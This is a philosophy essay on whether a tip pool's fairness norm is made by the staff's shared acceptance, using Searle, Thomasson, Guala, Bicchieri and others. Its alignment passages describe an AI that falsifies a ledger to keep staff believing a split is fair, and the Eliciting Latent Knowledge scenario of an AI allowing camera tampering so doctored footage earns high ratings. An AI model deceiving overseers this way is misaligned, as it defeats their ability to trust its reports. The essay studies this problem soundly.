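# Fairness norms as conventions: when shared acceptance makes the norm, and when people are wrong about it

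## Norms, beliefs about norms, and why a model might confuse them

A fairness norm is a rule about how a group should divide benefits, burdens or turns. Members treat it as binding on one another and uphold it by approval and disapproval. For example, a restaurant staff of 20 who pool their tips can split the pot equally or by hours worked, and whichever rule they have seems to be theirs partly because they accept it. The norm is therefore closely tied to people's beliefs about it. This creates a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Designers train many systems on human judgments, and a system that learns from what people call fair may learn their opinions about fairness instead of what is fair.

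### One tip pool, four separate facts

Xania Woodman, a bartender in Park City, Utah, told VinePair that the staff there split tips by hours, dividing the tips by the total hours worked by everyone in the pool. Suppose the staff of 20 take £1,200 on a Saturday, when twelve of them work eight hours and eight work three. An equal split gives everyone £60. A split by hours pays £10 for each of the 120 hours, so a full shift earns £80 and a short one £30.

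Suppose also that this staff always splits by hours. In private, 14 of the 20 would call equal shares fairer, including six full-shift workers who would lose £20 a night by them. Each of the 14 assumes that most of the others favour hours, so nobody objects. (Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think.) An observer could now record four different things about the restaurant:

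- What each worker thinks fair. This is a personal normative belief, one person's view of what people ought to do. It is a first-order belief. Fourteen workers favour equal shares and six favour hours.
- What each worker believes the others think fair. This is a normative expectation, and a second-order belief, since it is a belief about other people's beliefs. The 14 are wrong here.
- What the staff do. They split by hours. A worker's belief about what the others in fact do is an empirical expectation, and on this everyone is right.
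- What would be fair whatever anyone thinks. Nothing in the other three entries settles it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), social psychologists found mixed evidence that people's normative beliefs influence what they do, but their studies did not carefully separate personal beliefs from beliefs about others. Where researchers did separate them, it was often the second-order beliefs that affected behaviour. Warner and DeFleur, for example, reported in 1969 that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them rather than on what they personally thought right. Asking the waiters what their colleagues believe would predict next Saturday's split better than asking what they believe themselves.

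### The norm a group has and what is fair

The last entry in the list is the hardest to defend, because a standard of fairness has no obvious source other than people. Under British law on tips, for example, officials treat workers' agreement as evidence of fairness but not as proof.

Employers in England, Scotland and Wales who control tips must by law allocate them fairly. Under the UK government's *Code of practice on fair and transparent distribution of tips* (2024), they need not give all workers the same proportion, and may consider factors such as hours worked, type of role, seniority and what the customer intended. If the affected workers agree that a method is fair, this may help an employment tribunal conclude that it is, but only if the agreement is genuine and the method does not discriminate, directly or indirectly. In its guidance *Sharing tips fairly*, the conciliation service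 Acas also lists what employers agree with workers as one of the things fairness depends on, along with the type of workplace and the jobs people do.

The UK government's *Draft Revised Code of Practice on Fair and Transparent Distribution of Tips* (2026) shows the limits on agreement even more plainly. Employers would have to consult their workers and ideally reach broad agreement, but they should not treat a simple majority vote as the default, because it "may not produce a fair outcome" where the largest group would direct the money to itself. In the restaurant above, the twelve full-shift workers could outvote the other eight every time. The legal changes take effect on 1 January 2027, but McAllister (2026) reports in *Government confirms transition period for strengthened tipping law* that operators need not apply the new code until they next review their tipping policy, which they must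 do within three years of that policy's start.

Legal standards differ from moral ones, and Parliament can be wrong about fairness as easily as a kitchen's staff can. But the drafting relies on a distinction most people draw easily, between what norm a group has and whether that norm is morally fair. The first is a fact about the group, and an outsider can report it without endorsing the norm, as historians do with norms that discriminated against women and minorities.

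Some philosophers deny that this further matter is independent of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Gilbert Harman holds that moral truths result from social convention and are true only relative to a convention. The staff could still be wrong about fairness if Harman is right, since their split might violate the conventions of the wider society. But on his view they could not violate a standard independent of every convention.

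### Norm, convention and acceptance

A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group treats as binding on its members, which makes it different from a shared habit. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but nobody does so because others do, or feels entitled to complain when a neighbour skips a day. An observer also cannot always infer a norm from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who avoided receiving gifts and hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. Hardly anyone shared, but their efforts to avoid having to share are good evidence that they had a sharing norm.

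A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity would have served. Driving on the right is the usual example. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969. A regularity is a convention in some recurring situation if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
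- everyone prefers that all should conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would have preferred general conformity to some incompatible alternative, on the same proviso.

All of this must also be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The tip pool only partly meets these conditions. Both splits would work, and each worker may well prefer any settled rule to a quarrel at closing time. But the workers prefer different splits, since the short-shift workers are £30 better off under equal shares. The tip pool is more like another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a telephone call drops. Each caller would rather the other paid to ring back, but would pay rather than not talk at all.

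Conventions and social norms also differ in why people follow them. Once everyone else drives on the right, a driver has a selfish reason to do the same. But a waiter who finds a £20 note under a saucer has a selfish reason to pocket it, even if the others always put their tips in the pot, so sharing tips depends more on approval and disapproval. The two categories still overlap, because people tend to reproach those who break an established convention, and a convention about dividing money can easily become a norm.

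Collective acceptance is a group's shared recognition of a rule or a status. People can accept a rule without approving of it. A waiter who thinks the split by hours is unjust may still treat it as the rule, plan the month's rent around it and correct a colleague who adds up the hours wrongly. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed that a society has a rule if its members conform to it and accept it as a standard of behaviour. John Searle later extended the idea to what he called institutional facts, which hold only because a group accepts that one thing counts as another, as printed paper counts as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) sets out both accounts. Hart requires that people actually conform to the rule, while Searle makes institutional facts depend only on the community's attitudes.

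### What it means for a model to have a concept

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples, and nobody writes a definition of "fair" into the program. Saying that a model has a concept of fairness means that something in its internal calculations varies with whether a situation is fair and affects its outputs.

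Researchers can look for a concept from inside a model or from outside it. To look inside, they use a probe, a simple formula that tries to read an answer from the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which such probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. A model's output can therefore differ from what it represents internally.

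Researchers infer a model's belief from its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) collected many responses from a model about each case and estimated the single underlying belief that best accounted for them. It then compared this estimate with the probability the model gave when asked directly. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance, but for weak models it had considerably less.

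A model has separate concepts of "fair" and "believed fair" if the internal quantities that represent them can vary independently. Suppose the restaurant's manager trims the recorded hours of three kitchen porters and nobody notices. The staff think Saturday's split was fair, but it was not. A model with both concepts could represent both facts, while a model with only the concept of "believed fair" could not represent that the split was unfair.

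A designer has a practical reason to care which of these concepts a system pursues. If the owner hands the tip pool to an AI system whose goal is for the staff to believe the split is fair, a falsified ledger serves that goal as well as an honest one and may be easier to produce. *The Pointers Problem* illustrates the general point with an AI that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country that the snapshots don't show, so the person ranks it about level with a world that has no genocide, despite preferring the second. A system that learned only from such rankings would, in the terms of *The pointers problem distilled*, optimise people's estimates of what they value. People use those estimates because they have nothing better, but they care about the things they are estimating.

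### The diamond and the camera

The best-known version of this problem concerns a burglary. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People cannot follow most of what the machinery does, but they can watch the room through a camera. The system works in steps:

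1. A trained predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show afterwards.
2. People rate the predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage would earn a high rating, and carries it out.

Some sequences of actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the feed still shows the diamond on its pedestal. People rate the footage equally well in both cases because it looks the same. Yet the predictor predicted the doctored footage correctly only because it accounted for the tampering, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere inside it. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report that information.

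People can grade the model's answers only when they can tell what happened. In those cases, a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, can give the same answers as a human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the training feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that people would judge to be true.

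The problem is hard, but it has a right answer, because the diamond is either in the vault or not. If it is missing, that remains true even if every guard in the building believes it is safe. Someone could, in principle, open the door and look. Christiano and colleagues describe the facts at issue as fairly straightforward, and as objective properties of the outside world.

The restaurant has no such door, so anyone who wants to know the staff's rule must look at what the 20 do, think and expect of one another. If they all believe that the rule is hours, and hold one another to it, then it very probably is hours. If they all came to believe tomorrow that it was equal shares, and acted accordingly, the rule would change. A model that reported only their beliefs about the rule would therefore seldom be wrong about the rule. If people's beliefs help to make the rule what it is, what can they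 still get wrong about it, and what would lead a model to represent the rule and the beliefs separately?

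## How shared acceptance can make a norm, and which errors it rules out

If the staff's acceptance helps to make hours the rule, there should be some mistakes about the rule that they cannot make. Philosophers have mostly studied these mistakes through money, which raises the same puzzle in a simpler form. A banknote buys bread only because people recognise it as money, whereas a knife cuts because of its shape and hardness. Yet it is still a matter of fact whether the paper in someone's wallet is a £20 note.

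### Searle's theory of institutional facts

In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) uses "status function" for a function that an object or person can perform only because a group accepts that the object or person has a certain status. Banknotes and presidents, unlike knives, have status functions.

Groups create these statuses by accepting constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C" and make possible something that could not exist without them. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, starts from Searle's stock example of American currency, in which X is a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money, and C is the United States. A regulative rule, such as "drive on the right", governs something that people could do anyway. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, illustrates the contrast with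 chess and table manners. Chess cannot exist without its rules, but people can eat without any rule about which hand to use.

A status comes with what Searle calls deontic powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. Someone who holds dollar bills has the power to settle debts and taxes with them. Searle thinks these powers are the defining feature of institutions, because they give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to write an article has a reason to write it even after losing interest.

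So being money involves being regarded as money, though this applies to the type, not to every instance of it. Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, discusses a ten-dollar bill that falls from the printing press into a crack in the floorboards. Nobody ever thinks about that bill, but it is still worth ten dollars. Recognition is also not enough by itself. Larue points out that something must also function as money. If a town council declared pebbles to be money but no shop would take them, the town would not have a new currency.

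In the restaurant, the rule would be that a split by hours (X) counts as fair (Y) among this staff (C). On the £1,200 Saturday, a waiter who worked eight hours has a right to £80, and the others have a duty not to take it. On Searle's view, the right exists because the staff recognise it.

### Why a group cannot be wrong about the conditions it accepts

Amie Thomasson turned this theory into a precise claim about error by comparing institutional kinds with natural ones. Something is gold because its atomic number is 79, and people used gold for thousands of years without knowing that. A whole community could also be wrong about which things are gold. If everyone in it accepted that anything yellow and glittering in a rock is gold, pyrite would still be iron sulphide.

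Thomasson's first dependence principle, DP1, describes how institutional kinds differ. It covers kinds whose members are particular things, such as banknotes. For any such kind K, in symbols:

□ ∀x [ Kx ↔ ∃C ( A(∀y (Cy → Ky)) ∧ Cx ) ]

Here C is a set of conditions, "Cx" means that x meets all of them, and "A" means "the group collectively accepts that". DP1 is the claim that, necessarily, a thing is K if and only if it meets some set of conditions and the group accepts that whatever meets those conditions is K.

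For the restaurant, let K be "fair here" and let x be one night's split. Let C be the single condition that each worker's share is proportional to their hours worked. Then Saturday's split is fair here if the staff accept that splits by hours are fair here and Saturday's split was by hours.

From DP1 Thomasson derives a principle about knowledge, EP1:

□ ∀C [ A(∀y (Cy → Ky)) → ∀x (Cx → Kx) ]

In words, any conditions that the group accepts as sufficient for being K really are sufficient. The derivation is short:

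1. Suppose the staff accept that any split by hours is fair here.
2. Take any split by hours, whether or not anyone has given it a thought.
3. There is now a condition that the staff accept as sufficient and that this split meets. DP1 requires nothing more, so the split is fair here.
4. Nothing depended on which split it was, so every split by hours is fair here, which is what the staff accepted.

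Unlike the community with the pyrite, the staff cannot discover that they were wrong all along about this, because their acceptance sets the condition rather than describing one that already existed.

DP1 also rules out a split being fair here while the whole staff know nothing about what makes it fair. If any split is fair here, the staff must accept some condition that makes it fair, and by EP1 they are right about that condition. Gold, by contrast, can exist while nobody knows anything about what makes it gold.

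The guarantee has two limits. DP1 requires only that a split meet some accepted condition, so if the staff also accepted equal shares as sufficient, both methods would be fair here. EP1 concerns only the status "fair here", which this staff confers. A customer who calls the split unjust is not denying that the staff accept it, and EP1 gives no reason to think the customer is mistaken.

DP1 also looks circular, because "fair here" appears in what the staff accept. Brian Epstein discusses a similar worry about property in *Social Ontology* (2025) and shows that it need not arise. A community can agree to a statement that lists conditions and rights without using the word "property". The staff could likewise accept that whoever works 8 of the 120 hours may take 8/120 of the pot, and that nobody else may touch that share. "Fair here" would then be a convenient name for splits that respect those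 rights.

### Errors that acceptance leaves open

Thomasson warns readers not to exaggerate the result, and several kinds of mistake remain possible:

- The staff may accept a necessary condition that does not hold. Suppose they accept hours as sufficient, but also believe that a split is fair only if two people counted the cash. One Tuesday a waiter counts it alone and splits it by hours. That split meets a condition the staff accept as sufficient, so by DP1 it is fair here, and their belief about the two counters is false.
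- They may miss consequences of their own rule. If they accept that every hour worked counts, then the half-hour of mopping after closing counts, even if it has never occurred to anyone.
- They may misapply the rule to a case, for example by adding up the hours wrongly.
- They may be wrong about where the rule comes from. Thomasson's example is a society that believes God established its king, when in fact its own acceptance did. The staff may believe that the law requires a split by hours, although the government's code leaves employers a choice of methods.
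- They may be wrong about the past. Cowry shells are money only for as long as people accept them as money, and after that everyone may be mistaken about what once counted. All 20 workers could misremember the rule they had three years ago.
- One member may be wrong, because a group can accept a principle without every member accepting it. A waiter in the first week of the job may think the pool is equal. Thomasson adds that most members surely must accept the principle for the group to accept it.
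- Outsiders may be wrong about all of it.

Accepting a rule is easily mistaken for accepting its consequences. Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae (2018), in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, point out that Searle's formula describes acceptance of a general rule. To conclude that a group also accepts each case, we must assume that if it accepts a rule and accepts that a case falls under it, it accepts the result. A rule's practical effects are even easier to miss. Thomasson mentions Marxist and feminist claims that money and the division of labour have oppressive effects that nobody intended or noticed. Similarly, splitting tips by hours worked could drive away staff who can work only short shifts, without anyone connecting their departures to the split.

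Thomasson also distinguishes three things a person might know: that cowry shells are money, that they are money only because a group accepts them, and that the group does accept them. A worker may know that the rule here is to go by hours without knowing how firmly the others accept it. EP1 does not imply that members of a group can accurately judge what the others accept.

In the case of the miscounted ledger, suppose the three porters whose hours the manager trimmed had each worked a full shift that Saturday and lost two hours. The recorded total falls from 120 hours to 114, so the rate rises to about £10.53 an hour. Each porter receives about £63 instead of £80, while the other nine full-shift workers receive about £84 each. Everyone, including the porters, believes the split followed the rule. If the staff accept a split by hours worked, they are all wrong, because the shares were not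 proportional to the hours each person worked.

Khalidi argues, against Searle, that a whole group can misclassify a case. Searle imagined a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. He held that it would still be a party and not a war, because part of being a war is being thought to be one. Khalidi replies that a judge or a sociologist could correctly conclude that it was a street fight or a brawl, even if all the guests disagreed. Similarly, a border skirmish between two countries may grow into a war without anyone at the time considering it one.

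For some categories, however, a mistaken belief does settle the case. In Khalidi's example, an official may wrongly believe that an applicant for permanent residence has a criminal record, but the official's decision usually still determines whether the applicant is a permanent resident. The restaurant could work like this too. If the staff accept a split by the hours on the manager's sheet, the trimmed split was fair here, and the porters' complaint is that someone falsified the sheet. Whether wrong hours make the split unfair here therefore depends on exactly which condition the staff accept.

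### A trained model as an outsider

Thomasson says that outsiders have to discover the facts about a group's institutions and can get them wrong, just as everyone can with gold. A foreign historian's beliefs about medieval coinage don't help make anything a coin, so any of those beliefs could be wrong.

A language model trained on the restaurant's messages may well be in the historian's position. This is an inference from the principle, since Thomasson does not discuss machines. EP1 protects a group because the group's acceptance sets the condition. A split can count as fair among the staff without the model's acceptance, so the model's acceptance does not help set the condition. The model could be trained on ten thousand messages and still learn the wrong rule, for example because people write mostly about the nights when something went wrong.

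The model can easily avoid most such errors by copying the staff's settled view of the rule. If EP1 is true, that view cannot be wrong about which conditions are sufficient. Copying their view of a particular night is riskier, because the staff can be mistaken, like anyone else, about what happened to the porters' hours. The inference would also weaken if the staff began to settle disputes by asking the model and doing whatever it recommended. They would then be treating its output as part of their rule, and the model would no longer clearly be an outsider.

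### Social facts that need no beliefs about themselves

Thomasson's guarantee applies only to categories that can't exist unless people have beliefs about them. Many social facts don't require such beliefs. A population may be bigoted because of what its members believe about people of other races, even if none of them has any beliefs about bigotry. An economy can be in recession before anyone has the concept of a recession. Thomasson calls these kinds opaque, because the people whose attitudes and actions make up such a kind may know nothing about it.

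Khalidi sorts social kinds by whether the kind exists only if people have attitudes towards it, and whether something is a member of the kind only if people regard it as one. Epstein's book adds a combination that Khalidi leaves out, illustrated by a gift in a society whose members have no attitudes towards its gift economy as a system.

| Examples | Must people have attitudes towards the kind? | Must people have attitudes towards each instance? |
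|---|---|---|
| Recession, racism | No | No |
| Money, war | Yes | No |
| Prime minister, permanent resident | Yes | Yes |
| Gift (Epstein's addition) | No | Yes |

Searle eventually agreed that recessions can exist without anyone having attitudes towards recessions, but he described them as "systematic fallouts" of institutions, such as money, that do depend on people's attitudes towards those institutions. Racism remained in dispute. Searle argued that racists assign people a status that cannot exist unless someone represents it. Khalidi answers that racists must represent race but need not represent racism.

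*Kinds Before Their Concepts* (2026) is about how historians can explain the emergence of an opaque kind before anyone recognised it. Franda, however, argues in *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* that social categories have no natural boundaries independent of human thought, while accepting that social entities are real.

A fairness norm could in principle be opaque. Suppose senior waiters always get the tables by the window, where customers tip best, and a junior who takes one gets cold looks all evening. The staff might all sincerely say that the restaurant has no rule about tables. If the deference and the cold looks are enough for a norm, the staff have one they don't know about, and a model that learned only their stated beliefs would not learn it.

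### Guala's objection that acceptance makes groups infallible

The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks acceptance theorists start from the wrong thing. In *Précis of Understanding Institutions*, he repeats an Italian saying that traffic lights are regulation in Milan, a suggestion in Rome and decoration in Naples. The formal rule is the same in all three cities, so something else must explain why drivers in Milan stop.

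Guala explains effective rules as equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. On this "rules-in-equilibrium" view, an institution is a rule that people are motivated to follow, given what they expect others to do. Guala treats duties as costs that change people's incentives. If a waiter would mind colleagues' anger more than losing the £20 note under the saucer, sharing can be an equilibrium.

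Constitutive rules are then convenient labels. Following an argument by Frank Hindriks, Guala translates the rule about money into an instruction: if the Bureau issued a bill, use it to buy things or save it for later. The word "money" shortens this instruction without adding to its content. The restaurant's rule would similarly become "if you worked eight of the 120 hours, take eight 120ths of the pot".

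If Guala is right, Thomasson's guarantee does not hold. Guala, citing Thomasson's paper, objects that on some readings of the acceptance theory, members of a community could know their own institutions directly and without error. An economist could then learn what money is by asking people what they accept, which would make social science oddly easy. Guala thinks that an institution's function determines its nature, whatever people think about it, so a community may be wrong about what money is and even about whether the things it classifies as money are money. Guala (2010) had already argued in *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* that infallibility does not even follow from the theory of collective intentionality that supposedly supports it.

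Mäkelä and colleagues reply that the guarantee covers only a community's own members, so the economists who study it can still be wrong. It also covers only what holds in the members' own community. Americans accept that certain notes are money for them, which takes only a rough idea of what money is, perhaps no more than that it buys things. They can still hold a false theory of money in general, the kind of theory that economists investigate. In the same way, the staff can be right that splitting by hours is fair where they work while being completely wrong about what fairness norms are for or how they arise.

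They also argue that Guala's test for a worrying sort of dependence applies to too many cases. Guala accepts that some categories of people are real and open to scientific study even though their members change in response to being classified. But these categories also affect their members only if someone, perhaps the member, represents them as belonging. Mason (2020), in *Against Social Kind Anti-Realism*, opposes the broader inference that whatever depends on minds is not real. These replies seem right as far as they go. EP1 is a narrow principle, and it leaves nearly everything social scientists want to know open to discovery.

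A newer objection concerns borderline cases. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that if a group's attitudes fix what belongs to a social kind, the group has infallible access to the kind's boundaries, which leaves no room for vagueness. Yet economists disagree about what counts as money, and central banks measure it differently. The argument works against theorists who claim that members know exactly which things fall under their categories, but EP1 doesn't imply this. The staff can accept that shares should follow hours worked without having settled whether a cigarette break counts as work, and their rule is then vague because the condition they accepted is.

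Searle's reply to Guala and Hindriks is less conciliatory. They analyse a simple form of property as a pair of strategies: use the land if you occupied it first, and don't use it if the other person did. Searle objects that no right follows from these instructions, although an owner has a right. Promises are also a problem for their analysis, since a person's duty to keep a promise does not depend on whether other people keep theirs. Guala can represent the duty as a cost, which may predict what the person does. But a porter who is £17 short has a complaint even if nobody would ever have faced a cost for taking the money, and it is hard to see how costs alone explain that.

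The two theories differ about the tip pool when the staff accept one rule but follow another. Suppose the staff all accept that splitting tips by hours is fair here, but for six months the manager has handed out equal envelopes and everyone has taken one without objecting. According to DP1, a split by hours would still be fair here. Guala would probably compare the rule with a traffic light in Naples, since nobody is motivated to follow it. Researchers who asked the staff about their rule could therefore get a different answer from researchers who watched how the tips were divided, even if neither group made a measurement error.

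### What sets up a status and what earns it

Epstein's distinction between anchors and grounds clarifies much of this dispute. In *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, Epstein explains it with religious food rules. Suppose a society's clergy decree that meat is kosher or halal if it does not come from a pig and the slaughterer used a certain method. The decree is an anchor, because it sets the conditions. The animal's species and the way it died are grounds, because they make this particular piece of meat kosher or halal. If God rather than the clergy set the conditions, the anchor is different but the grounds are the same.

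In the restaurant, the staff's acceptance is the anchor and the hours people worked are the grounds. The manager who trimmed the porters' records did not change the anchor, since the staff went on accepting the same rule, but the false records hid the grounds. EP1 protects the staff from error about the conditions that their acceptance anchors, but not about the grounds. Readers can miss this distinction in DP1 because a single formula contains both the acceptance and the requirement that the case meet the accepted conditions.

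*Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* applies the distinction to Searle's account of money. The fact that the Bureau issued a bill grounds the bill's status as money, and that fact is not about any individual's attitudes. People's attitudes serve only as anchors, which make issue by the Bureau the condition for being money. So a bill under the floorboards can be money even though nobody knows it exists.

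The distinction also clarifies an ambiguity in questions about what might have been. Guala and Epstein discuss whether Genghis Khan would still have been a war criminal if nobody had adopted the Geneva Convention. One can answer yes, because he committed the atrocities that today's standards condemn, or no, because those standards would not have existed. Similarly, if the staff had accepted only equal shares, last Saturday's split would still have been fair by the rule they actually have, but not by the rule they would have had. A model asked whether a split "would have been fair" has to determine which rule the person means.

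Acceptance may not be the only anchor. Searle holds that collective acceptance anchors every constitutive rule, whereas Epstein thinks that different social kinds have different anchors, and that one kind may have several. American murder law, for example, depends on statutes, judges' interpretations and the written legal code. Epstein finds the simplest acceptance theory, on which a whole community explicitly agrees to a statement, inadequate. Most social kinds never had such an agreement. Even where one existed, people may have forgotten it and never lived by it, and it is doubtful that it would still bind them. A community might also agree to one set of conditions for a kind but set up a kind with different conditions.

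That last possibility matters most here because EP1 depends on DP1. If acceptance alone sets the conditions, the staff cannot be wrong about them. But the payroll software, the manager's power over the rota and ten years of habit may also help set the restaurant's rule. Then the staff could accept "hours worked" while the rule they live under is "hours worked, except that trainees get half". The more such things anchor a norm, the more room a group has to be wrong about its own rule.

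### Does an informal fairness norm fit the model?

Searle would probably not count the tip rule as an institution in his sense. He says that driving on the right is not one, because it does not generate rights and duties the way private property does. "Share tips by hours" looks similar. People could divide cash before anyone made a rule about it, and the rule involves no office like that of prime minister and no declared status like that of a banknote. Searle also says that all rules are normative but not all create obligations.

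On the other hand, the tip rule gives a waiter a claim to a particular £80, and the others owe it to that waiter to leave the money alone. This makes the rule much more like property than like a traffic rule. As with property, the share is the waiter's because the staff recognise it as such, since nothing about the coins marks them as belonging to that waiter. So the institutional model fits reasonably well with the part of the norm that determines who is entitled to what once the staff accept a rule, whether or not we call the result an institution.

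It fits much less well when the question is whether the staff have the norm at all. A norm is in some ways more like a law than like a banknote, because it is not a particular object. Thomasson has a separate principle, DP2, for abstract things such as laws and corporations. Under DP2, there is a K if and only if the group accepts that a K exists whenever certain conditions hold, and those conditions do hold. This suits legislation, since people accept that a law exists once a legislature has voted for it in the proper way. The restaurant has no such procedure, and nobody on the staff accepts that three cold looks and a muttered remark bring a norm into existence.

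So EP1 and DP2 do not guarantee that a group knows which informal norms it has. A norm may be more like bigotry or a recession, which consists of many people's attitudes and actions and can exist without anyone believing that it does. If the staff collectively accept that splits by hours are fair here, then such splits are fair here, but each of the 20 can be wrong about whether the staff collectively accept this.

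A group also doesn't need to put its acceptance into words. Thomasson grants that members of a community seldom think consciously about the relevant principles, and that they may accept them simply by treating some things as money and refusing others. Mäkelä and colleagues likewise say that the theorist attributes acceptance to a community from its behaviour, without claiming that the members have explicit thoughts about it. This allows for unwritten norms, but it also makes acceptance harder to identify. The 14 workers who privately favour equal shares still apply the rule that divides by hours, so the staff accept it if recognising a rule is enough, but not if they must also think it fair. Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires different attitudes from the one by Geoffrey Brennan and co-authors, and how far the staff can be wrong about their own rule depends on which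 attitudes are required.

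## Which attitudes make up the norm

Most philosophers who define norms think people's attitudes help make them, but they disagree about which attitudes. Some count what people privately think is right, if others know it. Others count what people believe about one another. The two approaches usually identify the same norms in a group whose members are right about each other's attitudes, so the best way to compare them is to look at a group whose members are wrong.

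### A restaurant where most people are mistaken

Suppose a second restaurant also has 20 staff, with the same shifts and the same £1,200 in the pot on a Saturday. Everyone takes an equal £60 without complaint. In private, 18 of the 20 think a split by hours is fair and equal shares are not. But 17 of the 20 believe most of their colleagues favour equal shares.

All 17 are wrong, because at least 17 of any worker's 19 colleagues favour splitting by hours. At least 15 people must both favour hours and wrongly believe that most of the others disagree with them. The other three workers either judge their colleagues correctly or have no opinion. Does this staff have a norm of equal shares, a norm of splitting by hours, or no norm?

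### Lewis's convention

Lewis's definition of a convention, which does not mention fairness, requires that everyone conform to a regularity, expect the others to conform, and want general conformity. They must also have similar preferences, there must be another regularity that would have worked too, and all of this must be common knowledge.

Equal shares look like a good candidate, with a split by hours as the alternative. Everyone takes an equal share and expects the others to do the same, but they may not all have the required preferences. A full-shift worker who took £80 from the pot would be £20 better off and would leave £1,120 for the other 19, or about £58.95 each. That worker prefers everyone to take £60 only if avoiding the resulting row is worth more than £20 to them.

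The staff's mistake about each other could also keep equal shares from being a convention in Lewis's sense. If people's preferences follow their opinions about fairness, most of the staff would prefer to split by hours but believe that most of the others would not. They would have similar preferences without knowing it, and Lewis requires the similarity to be common knowledge. So equal shares are a convention only if the staff care far more about having one settled method than about which method it is, and all know this about each other.

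Even then, equal shares might not be a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who see someone acting against everyone's preferences will reproach or distrust that person. Margaret Gilbert replies that this tendency doesn't make conventions normative by nature. In principle, a staff could take equal shares for years without anyone thinking they ought to.

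### Bicchieri's expectations

Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm does include an "ought", though only in what people believe about each other. According to Bicchieri (2017), in *Diagnosing Norms*, a rule of behaviour is a social norm if individuals prefer to follow it on condition that they believe two things:

- most people in their reference network follow the rule (an empirical expectation);
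- most people in that network think that people ought to follow it (a normative expectation).

The reference network is the set of people whose behaviour and opinions matter to the choice, in this case the other staff. The preference is conditional because people might choose differently if they lost either belief. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Bicchieri gives the example of someone who expects colleagues to go by seniority and so would not even ask for a salary in proportion to education.

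To see why the definition needs the normative expectation, suppose two waiters each decide whether to put their cash tips in the pot. Without a norm, each does best by pocketing the tips while the other shares, so expecting the other to share gives neither a reason to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Bicchieri's theory, a norm changes how people with the right expectations rank the outcomes. Sharing together rises from second-best to best, and pocketing while the other shares falls from best to third-best. Each waiter now does better by sharing if the other shares, but still does better by pocketing if the other pockets, so the preference for sharing remains conditional.

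On this definition, the second restaurant has a social norm of equal shares. All 20 expect the others to take equal shares, and 17 believe that most of the others favour doing so. It makes no difference that 18 of the 20 privately disagree. *Diagnosing Norms* also treats a rule as a social norm in a similar case, where most members of a group dislike the rule but everyone thinks the others support it.

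The verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that the 17 believe their colleagues think people ought to take equal shares, and that this "ought" is more than advice. Bicchieri's example of mere advice is friends who think someone ought to diet for health reasons but would never punish bad eating habits. The second is that the staff's willingness to take £60 depends on what they expect others to do and think. If they would take whatever the manager handed them regardless of what others did or thought, they are not following a social norm. If they take £60 only because the others do, equal shares are what Bicchieri calls a descriptive norm, like a fashion. Researchers can test this by asking people what they would do if most of their colleagues behaved differently, although Bicchieri considers this less precise than an experiment that changes people's expectations.

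In a footnote, *Diagnosing Norms* allows that a norm may exist but go unfollowed when people's expectations are not met. Splitting by hours might seem to be a second, unfollowed norm in the restaurant, since the staff might well be willing to split that way if they thought that the others did so and approved. But Bicchieri wrote in 2006 that a norm exists only if enough people believe that it exists and applies to the situation, and expect enough others to follow it. Nobody in the restaurant believes that it has an hours rule, so splitting by hours is not a norm there. The two passages do not fit together perfectly, since the one from 2006 seems to rule out norms that nobody expects others to follow.

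### Brennan and colleagues' normative attitudes

Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood start from what people themselves think right. In their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, a group has a normative principle P as one of its norms exactly when two things are true:

- a significant proportion of the group hold normative attitudes that correspond to P;
- a significant proportion of the group know that this is so.

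Gaus (2014), in a review of *Explaining Norms*, explains that the attitudes can be beliefs about what people ought to do, demands on others, reactions such as resentment, or dispositions to have any of these. A principle can be a norm even if nobody obeys it.

Equal shares fail this test because at most two workers think they are right, and the 17 who believe that most of their colleagues think so cannot know it, since it is false. A split by hours meets the condition about attitudes, since 18 workers favour it. But at most three workers judge their colleagues' views correctly, and three out of 20 is hardly a significant proportion. So the restaurant has no norm about dividing tips, even though all 20 people divide them the same way every night.

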